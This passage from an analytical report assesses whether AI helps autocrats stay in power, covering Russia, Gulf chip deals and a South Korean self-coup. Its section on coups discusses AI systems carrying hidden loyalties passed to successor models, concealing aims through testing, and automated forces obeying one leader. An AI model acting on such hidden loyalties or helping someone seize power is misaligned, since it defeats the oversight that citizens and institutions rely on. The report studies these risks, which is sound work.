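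Russia is much weaker in the technology it would need to replace officials and soldiers. Western governments banned exports of advanced chips to Russia after the invasion, and TSMC stopped making the processors Russian firms had designed. Russian factories can only make chips several generations old. Smugglers and intermediaries bring in some modern chips at higher prices. This supply is enough for cameras, but large data centres are hard to build with it. The state bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex have their own language models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, but neither is close to the frontier. T-Bank, another large lender, built its T-pro model on Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model.

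The shortage does little to limit police surveillance, but it makes an early attempt to automate the whole Russian state unlikely. The army is learning a lot about drones in Ukraine, but it is still commanded by people, who can turn against the president.

### The Wagner mutiny

On 23 June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, announced that his men would march against the leaders of the defence ministry. By the next morning they held the headquarters of Russia's southern military command in Rostov-on-Don. A column drove north towards Moscow, shot down several military aircraft and came within about 200 kilometres of the capital. It met little resistance on the ground. President Vladimir Putin called the mutiny treason that morning, but by the evening accepted a deal, brokered by the Belarusian president, that let Prigozhin go free. Prigozhin died two months later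 when his plane crashed.

Wagner's mutiny is a useful test because insiders have removed far more dictators than crowds have. The state had paid for and equipped Wagner's forces. If surveillance reliably protected a ruler from insiders, Prigozhin should have been easy to stop. He had been insulting the defence minister on Telegram for months. The ministry had ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended his independence, and he had publicly refused.

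The state did get a warning. Viktor Zolotov, who commanded the National Guard, said afterwards that leaks from Prigozhin's camp had pointed to a mutiny between 22 and 25 June. American officials told reporters that their intelligence agencies had also seen Prigozhin preparing. Zolotov's account suggests the warning came from people close to Prigozhin rather than from cameras or software, though Zolotov had an interest in claiming that the authorities had known.

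Knowing about the plot did not stop it. Putin had let Prigozhin build a private army because he needed it in Ukraine, where it had just taken the city of Bakhmut, and because a rival force kept the generals in check. Arresting him early would have meant confronting thousands of experienced fighters. Once the column was moving, anyone could see it on the motorway, but the problem was finding soldiers willing to stop it. Most officers neither joined Prigozhin nor fought him. Better surveillance would have told Putin more about a danger he already knew about and had chosen to tolerate.

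The mutiny still doesn't prove that surveillance is useless against armed insiders. The security services may have stopped other plots before outsiders heard of them, and a record of only the plots that went ahead makes surveillance look bad. Prigozhin was also unusual in complaining so publicly. A quiet conspiracy among colonels would leave fewer public signs, but a system that read their messages and tracked their phones might expose it.

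Wagner's 2023 march could not have taken place if its equipment had worked only on the president's orders, but the weapons worked for whoever held them. That kind of presidential control belongs to the second stage of AI, and Russia didn't have it then.

### Russia with and without AI

Putin had already ruled for two decades when Moscow's citywide system began. He had defeated the mass protests of 2011 and 2012 with arrests, new laws and state television. Since then he has jailed or exiled the leading opposition figures, and Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Putin could have used these methods without cameras, so he would probably still be in power without them.

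Base rates support the same conclusion. If a personal dictatorship has a 7% chance of falling each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting the seven years from the start of 2020 to the end of 2026. If AI had halved the yearly risk, that chance would have been 78%, so survival was more likely than collapse either way.

Facial recognition has probably made it easier for Moscow's police to find known opponents, and the register has probably made it harder to dodge the draft. To show that the cameras did more than save effort, a researcher would need to find that protest fell faster in Moscow than in Russian cities that got them later, given the same number of police and the same laws. The best evidence that the register did more than save effort would be a large new mobilisation that the regime pushed through without another mass flight or serious unrest.

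Strong evidence that AI protects autocrats from insiders would be a plot by officers in the security services that software detected and human informers missed. Even stronger evidence would be a crisis in which soldiers refused to obey and the ruler stayed in power because machines did the soldiers' work. Nothing like that happened in Rostov in 2023 or in Tehran in 2026.

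## Assessing the Gulf monarchies' computing deals with US firms

The Gulf monarchies' computing deals with American firms will probably make their rulers only slightly harder to remove over the next ten years. American companies will operate most of the planned capacity, and the ruling families already had money, foreign protection and effective police. The deals could matter far more if AI becomes able to replace officials and soldiers, because the rulers would already own some of the chips they needed.

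### What the three governments have agreed

The largest project is a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced in May 2025 during President Trump's visit to the Gulf. It would draw up to 5 gigawatts of power. That could equal a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The first part, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, will cost about $30 billion. The local AI firm G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

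EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that in late October the first 200 megawatts were still due to start before the end of 2026. Plans for the other 4 gigawatts are less settled. Reuters found in September that officials were likely to replace the single campus with smaller sites across the country because of Iran's attacks. G42 replied that work was going ahead as planned.

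Humain, Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). Earlier the same day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000. In October 2026 it announced a much smaller programme with Nvidia, for around 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. The first phase starts this quarter, and larger ones should follow from mid-2027.

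Humain's other plans include a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's company xAI, up to 1 gigawatt with the chipmaker AMD and Cisco by 2030, and 250 megawatts with Together AI, a cloud company. Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI* describes the last two. In September the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah reported that Humain wanted to build more than 6 gigawatts in all and was trying to raise a first $2.5 billion from investors (*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026). At Stargate UAE's prices, 6 gigawatts would cost $180 billion. The announced totals are a poor guide to what the Saudi government will control until far more of the money and chips arrive.

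The UAE gained much freer access to advanced AI chips on 10 July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in the Federal Register, lets UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, import these chips without a licence. G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, can do the same. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. Other buyers still need a licence, including state-owned companies that the US government has not approved by name. As the law firm Squire Patton Boggs points out, press reports therefore exaggerated when they suggested that the whole country was exempt.

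On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to allow up to 300,000 advanced chips into Qatar through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) compares this with the 35,000 chips that Saudi Arabia and the UAE could each buy in 2025. That comparison overstates Qatar's lead, because the July rule has since removed the ceiling for approved buyers in the UAE. Qatar's allowance is also a maximum, and its state AI company, QAI, was still installing early equipment with a local data-centre firm in October, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026).

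### Who runs the chips and who may use them

A ruler can use AI without anyone's permission if his own company operates the chips. When an American company operates them for its own customers, he gets rent and perhaps goodwill in Washington, but the arrangement gives him no AI to use.

This distinction is clearest in the Qatari deal. QAI may have up to 100,000 chips, and the other 200,000 must go to data centres that American companies operate. Dow Jones says the American companies will own those data centres, but the Commerce Department says only "operated", so their owner could be Qatari. In Abu Dhabi, G42 will build Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to EnterpriseAM. In Saudi Arabia, 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's October plan are for an American customer that Humain has not named (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing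 plan* (2026)).

| Capacity | Operator | Main users | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI's customers, including the UAE government | First 200 megawatts due by the end of the year |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus, 4 gigawatts | Not settled | American firms and G42 | Under redesign |
| Chips for UAE government agencies, no limit | The agencies | The agencies, including the armed forces | Allowed since July; purchases not public |
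| Humain's October plan, 84 megawatts | Humain | 50 megawatts for an American customer, the rest not announced | First phase starting |
| Humain and xAI, 500 megawatts | Humain and xAI | Mainly xAI | Announced in November 2025 |
| Qatar, 100,000 chips | QAI | QAI and its customers | Allowed in November |
| Qatar, 200,000 chips | American companies | Their customers | Allowed in November |

Some of the deals are stated in chips and others in power, but they can be compared using Humain's figures, which imply about 3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 35,000 chips that G42 could buy in 2025 would draw around 110 megawatts, about a ninth as much as Stargate UAE. QAI's 100,000 would draw about 310 megawatts. Those are large computing centres, though much smaller than the gigawatt projects in headlines.

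The July rule could change this balance in the UAE, because the army can now buy its own chips. The exclusion of state contractors limits the effect a little, since an agency without engineers can't hand the chips to just any local firm to run, though it could still use G42 until at least April 2027.

A ruler could also take over the American data centres on his territory. Amodei mentions this danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*, though China worries him more. The ruler would get the chips but perhaps not the models, which the company could delete or keep encrypted, so he might have to use open-weight ones. He would also lose future chip deliveries and offend the United States, which protects him. Confiscation is therefore a bad plan for a ruler who feels safe, though a plausible last resort if he expects to fall anyway.

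### Income that needs few citizens

The rentier-state argument holds that foreign income frees a government from bargaining with taxpayers. AI fits this argument even better than oil does in one respect, because a data centre employs few people once it is running and its customers can all be abroad. EconoTimes reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE. The UAE and Saudi Arabia see the projects as a way to rely less on oil and gas.

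Income from the computing deals will be modest for some time. No one has published figures for it, so these estimates are rough. If Stargate UAE earned a 10% annual return on its $30 billion cost, it would bring in $3 billion a year. Exports of 3 million barrels of oil a day at $70 a barrel bring in about $77 billion a year. The full 5 gigawatts, at the same cost per gigawatt and the same return, would earn $15 billion a year, about a fifth as much as the oil. American partners might also take part of the profit.

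A state can also fund itself more easily from oil than from data centres. Gulf oil usually sells for several times what it costs to pump, and the government keeps most of the difference. Data centres compete globally and have to replace their chips every few years, which means much of their revenue goes to Nvidia.

The monarchies also do not need AI to avoid taxing people today. None of the six has a personal income tax, and Oman, one of the less wealthy, plans to introduce the first in 2028. The argument that AI income matters is therefore strongest for the decades when demand for oil falls. Other Gulf rulers might then have to tax their citizens and give them a say in government in return, and AI income could let them avoid both.

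Even so, foreign income hasn't stopped people from wanting a say in government. Kuwaitis pay no income tax and receive generous state benefits, yet their National Assembly caused the government serious trouble until the emir suspended it in 2024. Extra revenue would have done little to help him suspend it, since he needed a decree and obedient police.

### American protection

If American companies keep tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips in a country, the US government has another reason to defend its ruler. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) argues that the Gulf's importance to the United States no longer rests only on oil, shipping lanes and military bases. The UAE is closer to Washington than before. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) links the July rule to the UAE's growing role in American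 strategy towards Iran.

But the United States protected these monarchies long before they had data centres. In 1991 it drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait and put the emir back on his throne. In October 2025, more than a year before the chip deal, Trump promised by executive order to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. The new agreements on AI promise much less than military protection. In November 2026 the UAE and Qatar signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains. According to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026), it proposes working groups and a "common understanding" of which technologies are sensitive.

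The data centres are also exposed to attack. In March Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, whose location had not been public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Reuters reports that Emirati officials are now considering underground buildings, interceptors against drones and missiles, and sites inside mountains for military data. If a ruler depended on AI to run his state, his enemies would therefore have a new way to disable the state.

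Foreign protection is also of little use against the ruler's own relatives. In 1995 Sheikh Hamad of Qatar deposed his father, and the United States kept working with the new emir. American companies want a friendly government that supplies reliable electricity, and another prince from the same family could provide that. Data centres might make Washington more hostile to a revolution, since nobody would know what the revolutionaries planned to do with the chips. The computing deals therefore protect the dynasty more than the ruler, and mainly against dangers that American bases already reduced.

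### Government and policing run on AI

Abu Dhabi has gone furthest in using AI for ordinary administration. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed four agreements there on 2 November 2026. One covers a project to rewrite government rules in a form AI can read, so that models can check permit and certificate applications. The first pilot is for food imports. The computing takes place inside the UAE, and officials still make the final decisions. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) adds that the department in charge plans to make AI agents part of its workforce. In Saudi Arabia, Amazon and Humain have agreed to create a marketplace of AI agents for government services (Amazon, 2025).

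Using AI to speed up food-import permits moves rules and decisions into software that could later run with fewer officials, though faster permits do little by themselves to protect a ruler from being overthrown. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, says Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every government agency in the country to the most advanced models. If AI later handled most cases from start to finish, a ruler would have less to fear from officials who refuse or delay his orders. But he would rely on OpenAI, which can refuse requests or close an account, unless he ran other models on his own chips.

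None of these announcements covers police surveillance, which was already widespread in the UAE. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials considered ToTok, a popular messaging app, to be a spying tool of the Emirati government. The app's makers denied this. Surveillance of text also needs far less computing capacity than the deals would add, and a Gulf government could have acquired enough chips for it without them. If one chip running a small model can process 10,000 tokens a second, fewer than 20 chips could process all the messages in a country of 10 million people.

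The number of chips matters because it limits how many people a ruler could replace with AI. If one chip could run ten AI workers at once, QAI's 100,000 chips could run a million, which is more than the number of Qatari citizens. Today's models still can't do most officials' jobs without supervision, and AI can't put down a riot without machines on the street, however many chips it runs on. But if models improve enough, a Gulf ruler will already have the chips to use them, while Russia's president will have to smuggle chips in.

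The July rule also lifts special American restrictions on supplying the UAE with items for long-range missiles and drones, and lets approved government buyers obtain more military equipment without individual licences. It does the same for some goods the United States restricts for "crime control" reasons, a category that includes police equipment. The stated purpose is to strengthen a military partner against Iran. Still, these clauses deserve more attention than the ones about data centres from anyone worried about automated armies.

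### Stakes in AI companies

Gulf rulers are also buying stakes in the companies that build frontier AI. Abu Dhabi invests mainly through MGX, a fund that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs. MGX co-led a funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). It also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round (MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Doubles Down on AI*). Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a further round of $20 billion to $30 billion in early November, as OpenAI signed its Abu Dhabi agreements, according to Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026).

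A company that hopes for billions from a government has reason to avoid offending it. Amodei acknowledged this in a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in July 2025. He wrote that taking Gulf money would probably enrich dictators and that the prospect of more investment could give the investors some soft power, but he still wanted to seek the money. The most likely favours to such a government are early access, local engineers and a reluctance to ask how its security services use the company's products.

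There is no evidence so far that a Gulf investor has changed how a frontier model behaves or obtained the model itself. Co-leading a funding round doesn't mean holding a large share of the company, and both firms have many other investors. The investments also give Washington leverage, because it can easily freeze assets held in America, as it did with the Russian central bank's dollar reserves in 2022.

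In the UAE, Sheikh Tahnoun is in charge of both the investments and the chips. He controls G42, chairs MGX and advises the president, his brother, on national security. Nothing suggests that he wants to replace his brother. But if AI became the main instrument of rule in Abu Dhabi, the ruler's safety would depend heavily on one relative.

### What Washington can withdraw

The United States has changed its policy on Gulf chips several times in two years. Dow Jones notes that the US government prohibited large exports before 2025, for fear that the chips would reach China. It then approved a fixed number for two companies, removed the licence requirement for some buyers in the UAE, and gave Qatar a quota. The permission for G42 and Core42 ends automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department renews it. Under the rule, the two firms are expected either to become American companies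 by then or to apply again. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the department also tightened controls on chip sales to some data centres abroad and added licence requirements for five more countries.

This gives Washington real power over a king who wants the newest chips, but a cut-off would take effect slowly. Although OpenAI could end its service within hours, chips that the king's company already held would keep working for perhaps five years and could run any open-weight model. Washington therefore has the most power over him while he is still building, and less once he has a large stock of his own chips.

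It is also unclear whether Washington would use that power on behalf of the king's subjects. The Qatari deal strictly limits who may enter the buildings or log in from outside, and it requires operators to check who their customers are. The Commerce Department will monitor compliance. These terms should make it harder to pass computing power to China. But a secret police force renting chips from QAI might pass all these checks, because it could identify itself truthfully. Neither the Qatari announcement nor the July rule contains any condition about repression at home. A future administration could add one, but for now the king is accountable to the White House mostly for his foreign ties.

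### The argument in Washington

American officials defend the deals as good business and good strategy. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued in May 2025 that the UAE would pay for AI infrastructure in the United States "at least as large and powerful" as its own, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, which makes it harder for Chinese suppliers to take America's place. The Commerce Department says the UAE now has a good system for stopping the resale of sensitive technology. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the programme behind the project as "rooted in democratic values", although the UAE is a closed autocracy.

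The critics mostly worry about China too. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Saudi Arabia has defence technology agreements with China and that its oil company, Aramco, openly uses Chinese models. In November 2026 the leading Democrat in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to pass several bills on chip controls, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wanted export controls in the annual defence bill. A scandal at Nvidia had given them new arguments. It led the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign, though he has since returned. Hancock quotes Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who thinks the existing deals are safe because they rest on agreements between governments.

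Another criticism concerns money. The UAE has pledged to invest more than $1.4 trillion in the United States, and it used $2 billion of cryptocurrency from World Liberty Financial, a Trump family business, to invest in another crypto company. Although this doesn't prove that anyone traded chips for favours, it gives people reason to doubt that the administration would enforce conditions that the UAE dislikes.

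The two camps argue mainly about whether the chips will stay in the Gulf. The chips that do stay matter most for entrenching autocrats. Keeping China from using any of the chips would protect American interests, but a Gulf king could still use his own share against his critics. On entrenchment, the strongest argument for the deals is that the monarchies might otherwise use Chinese equipment with no American operator involved. That is a fair argument for the 200,000 chips that American firms will run in Qatar, but a weaker one for the 100,000 that they won't run.

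### How much longer the monarchies might last

Monarchies have ended at a rate of about 2% a year, and the rate for the six Gulf monarchies is probably lower. Their ruling families have all kept power since 1971, apart from seven months of Iraqi occupation in Kuwait. That is about 330 country-years without a lasting fall, so the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.9% a year. The sample understates the risk because it includes only monarchies that still exist. A yearly risk of 1% is a reasonable starting point.

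| Effect of the deals on the yearly risk | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% | 82% |
| Cut by a tenth | 0.9% | 91% | 83% |
| Cut by half | 0.5% | 95% | 90% |

A fair guess is that the deals as they now stand cut a Gulf monarchy's risk of falling by about a tenth, mostly through closer American protection and, later, income. That adds about one percentage point to its chance of surviving the next ten years, which is too little to count as entrenchment. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and in a bad war the data centres might do a ruler more harm than good.

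Halving the risk would take AI that could replace officials and soldiers, and enough chips under the ruler's own control to run it. The UAE and Qatar are on course to have the chips. The clearest warning sign would be a shift from computing capacity run by American firms to capacity run by armies and interior ministries. The July rule already lets the UAE's army and interior ministry import advanced chips without a licence.

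## Judging what AI adds to coups and self-coups in democracies

Self-coups in democracies have mostly failed when soldiers and party allies deserted the leader, so AI would help a plotter most by replacing the people who can desert. No democracy has automated its army or civil service enough for that. An elected leader could much sooner use AI to run the administration with fewer officials who might object, and this slower takeover is the more likely danger for the next few years.

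### Doing without accomplices

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three developments that would let someone stage a coup with few or no human supporters: AI staff loyal to one leader, loyalties hidden inside AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest systems for a few people. For all three, the paper assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as planning and hacking. In April 2025, many researchers and company leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

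A leader who wants AI staff that obey only him may not have to hide it. A president is often commander-in-chief, so he can openly ask that military robots follow his orders. Forethought imagines an army that trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, so that some of them carry out illegal orders. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says current American law might allow robots that simply follow the president.

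Before machines could take soldiers' place in a coup, they would have to do a soldier's job without human help, and the army would need many of them in service. They wouldn't have to replace every soldier, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Armies in late 2026 are far from this, because they still consist of people.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the army or the government while secretly working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. It could also help build its successors and pass the loyalty on, so the army might test a system that inherited its loyalty from one that developers had compromised several generations earlier. For this to happen, the system must be able to conceal its aims through long and careful testing, AI must do so much of the company's research that no engineer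 notices, and the government must buy the result.

Researchers have already trained models to hide simple aims, but Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was easy to discover and took a lot of skilled human work to insert. The need for that work is falling. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Its engineers could still notice tampering, but they do less of the work themselves.

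Exclusive access differs in that it could help a group seize power even if the army and the government use no AI. A small group with far better AI than everyone else could outplan its opponents and break into their computers. Its lead would have to be large and last long enough to use, and the people around its leaders would have to lack the same access. Something like this already happens on a small scale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, its model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations, but in June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. Two months is a short lead now, but if AI made research ten times faster, it would equal almost two years of progress at today's pace.

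### Why a minority of the army can be enough

On AXRP, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that most soldiers in a military coup will join whichever side they expect to win, because few want to fight their own comrades. Plotters therefore try to persuade every unit that the others have already joined, which is why they used to capture radio stations. A tenth of the army can succeed if the other nine-tenths never find out that most of them oppose the coup.

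In an old democracy the same reasoning protects the government. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so an officer who joined a plot would expect to lose. Military AI systems could weaken this protection because they don't wait to see what other units do. Davidson thinks a plotter could win with 10% of these systems on his side if the other 90% were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. That design would let whoever moved first take power, though designers might think it was the safe choice.

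Suppose a self-coup needs ten commanders to obey, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 11%. If machines that always obey replace five of them, it rises to 33%. Singh's argument implies that real commanders don't decide independently, since one who sees others refuse is more likely to refuse himself. A few human commanders in key positions could therefore still stop a largely automated coup if other people could see them refuse.

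### South Korea's martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea considered martial law for months before declaring it. At a dinner in March 2024, his defence minister and intelligence chief both objected to the idea. Yoon later moved the defence minister to another post and replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, whom he had known since school. Kim, who helped Yoon declare martial law that December, had asked lawmakers at his confirmation hearing in September whether they thought the army would even follow such an order.

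Yoon announced martial law on television at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December. According to the constitutional law blog ICONnect, about 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to the National Assembly, and more than 200 soldiers followed around midnight. Won (2025), in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, writes that Yoon ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament and tried to locate politicians and judges. Troops also went to the election commission.

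Several people then refused or delayed. Officers who controlled the airspace over Seoul kept the special forces' helicopters waiting for about 40 minutes because nobody had told them the purpose of the flight. The special forces commander testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and bring the lawmakers out, which he did not do. A colonel from the capital's defence command received a similar order from his superior and told his reinforcements to stop short of the Assembly. A deputy head of the intelligence service said he had ignored a request to help find and arrest politicians on a list.

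Meanwhile lawmakers climbed over the walls, and citizens crowded around the building. At about 1 a.m. the 190 of 300 members who had reached the chamber, including some from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Under the constitution the president must lift martial law if a majority of all members demand it, and Yoon's cabinet lifted it at 4.30 a.m. Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, credits the citizens, the lawmakers and the votes from Yoon's party as well as the hesitant troops. The result might have been different if any one of these had been missing.

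The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 by eight votes to none. The eight included justices whom Yoon or his party had appointed (The Boston Globe, *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*). In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors want the death penalty, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

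Two other cases concern what Yoon did before and after that night. In July the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for bypassing his cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On 4 December 2026 an appeal court gave him 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones into North Korea to provoke an attack that would justify martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

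The courts have also pursued those who helped him. In November the Supreme Court overturned a 15-year sentence for the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, and ordered a retrial. It held that his efforts to call a cabinet meeting before the declaration were not a crime. But Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) reports that his conduct afterwards counted as taking part, including pressing ministers to sign and discussing a blockade of parliament. Such convictions give the next prime minister or general a strong reason to refuse to take part, but they would have no effect on an AI system.

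### The same night with automated forces

Suppose that Yoon had commanded machines able to do everything his soldiers and police could do, and that they had obeyed only him.

| What stood in Yoon's way | With automated forces loyal to him |
|---|---|
| Air controllers held up the helicopters | Gone, unless the software itself required a stated purpose |
| Commanders did not remove the lawmakers | Gone |
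| Lawmakers climbed the walls and citizens crowded the gates | Weaker, though machines might have had to injure people on live television |
| Members of his own party voted against him | Unchanged, if they could still meet |
| The Constitutional Court removed him | Unchanged in law, but somebody would have had to enforce the ruling |
| His guards gave way at the second attempt to arrest him | Gone |

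Machines that obeyed President Yoon would probably have emptied South Korea's National Assembly before it could vote to lift martial law. The vote came only two and a half hours after he declared it, and the troops' helicopters were delayed for a quarter of that time. Yoon's guards matter almost as much. In January 2025 about 200 of them blocked the first attempt to arrest him, but twelve days later most of them stood aside. Robots ordered to protect him would not have done so.

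Yoon would still have had to govern a rich country in which his approval rating had fallen as low as 17%. Lawmakers could have met somewhere else, unions could have called strikes, and civil servants could have stayed at home. If AI could have replaced only his soldiers, he would have faced a long struggle instead of losing within six hours. He could have been confident of winning only if AI could also have done the strikers' work.

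Surveillance and other first-stage AI would have added much less. It could have helped Yoon's men find the politicians on the arrest list, but the lawmakers who mattered most were already easy to find in the parliamentary chamber. Yoon lacked people willing to go in and remove them.

An automated army would not necessarily have obeyed him, though. If its designers had told it to follow the law, it would have had to determine within minutes whether the declaration was legal. The Constitutional Court took 111 days and 114 pages to decide that question, even though it was unanimous. A narrower rule, such as never stopping a parliament from meeting, would have been much easier to apply because it doesn't require settling the limits of emergency power.

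### Taking over through the administration

An elected leader can avoid a defeat like Yoon's by removing the limits on his power gradually. Slow takeovers were common before AI, but they required many officials to carry out the leader's orders. In a scenario described by Forethought, a popular president announces that AI will be used throughout the executive branch and that it must put his directives first, with only minimal checks that they are legal. Some officials resign and newspapers protest, but the courts let him go ahead.

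Each step could look like ordinary management. The president might first automate routine work, such as answering letters and checking forms, and cut staff because the software is cheaper. He could then dismiss or transfer the lawyers and inspectors who object to particular orders, as Yoon did with his defence minister. Until now, a leader who dismissed many experienced officials soon had trouble running the state. AI would reduce that trouble by taking over their work, even if it did the work somewhat worse.

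A leader attempting a self-coup wouldn't have to replace every official with software, because a few offices, such as the public prosecutors, the tax authority and the election commission, can do the most to obstruct him. Software that did their work would have no career to protect and no reason to talk to a journalist. Forethought is particularly worried about automating the election commission, because the commission's purpose is to restrain the people in power.

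Cheap AI would also let the government enforce laws that it now mostly ignores for lack of staff. Suppose 10,000 people donate to the opposition and a fifth of them have broken some minor tax rule. If the tax authority can investigate only 100 of them a year, it will find about 20 offenders. With software that can check all 10,000, it will find about 2,000, and every case will be legally sound. The donors' main protection would then be the courts, which would take years to hear 2,000 cases. But the threat of prosecution alone might stop the donations.

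This route requires much less of AI than a robot army does. Models can already read files, apply rules and draft decisions, though they still make mistakes that people have to correct. A government would also have to connect them to its databases and give them authority to act, which takes years in most countries. As of late 2026, no democracy is known to have given such authority to systems that one leader controls.

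Voters can still stop a leader who takes this route. Orbán controlled Hungary's administration for 16 years and then lost office in an election. AI would help such a leader only if it also changed the election result or let him ignore it. Forethought expects exclusive access to the strongest systems to help change the result through better strategy and persuasion. The opposition can also use AI, so this advantage depends on the government having much better systems than its rivals.

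### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most governments will buy their AI from private companies, so a company could refuse a government's demands, as soldiers and officials sometimes have. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department is the best evidence so far on whether such a refusal would work. Anthropic asked for assurances that the department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

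Two courts have ruled differently on two versions of the designation, which rest on different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

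The appeals court's reasoning matters more here than the result. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But a company can restrain a president only if it has some influence over how its models behave. Under this reasoning, the government can exclude a supplier for keeping the power to refuse.

The government's worry is still reasonable. A company that can change how a military system behaves could stop an illegal order, but it could also interfere with a legal one or build in a hidden loyalty. Giving the army full control of the software protects against a coup by the company's head, but it also makes the army easier for a president to misuse.

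The dispute suggests that a supplier can warn the public but can't do much more alone. Anthropic's refusal revealed the government's position, and the California ruling gives other companies some protection if they speak out. But the refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from turning to OpenAI, which announced its own agreement within hours of the break in February. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out similar uses, but a government with several suppliers can favour the one that sets the fewest restrictions.

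Forethought counts terms of service among the safeguards that a government can't remove alone. A government does need the supplier's consent to rewrite a contract, but the Defense Department didn't need to rewrite the contract if it could punish the supplier and hire another. Terms of service would restrain a president much better if all the leading companies insisted on the same ones, or if Congress wrote them into law.

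### Rival developers and cautious armies

Several companies build frontier AI, which sceptics can cite as a reason no plotter would have sole control of it. Forethought agrees that the danger would be much greater with a single developer, but expects the number of developers to shrink as costs rise and as AI speeds up its own development. A government might also merge the leading projects for security. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The same three companies have the strongest public models in late 2026, so the number of leading companies has not fallen yet.

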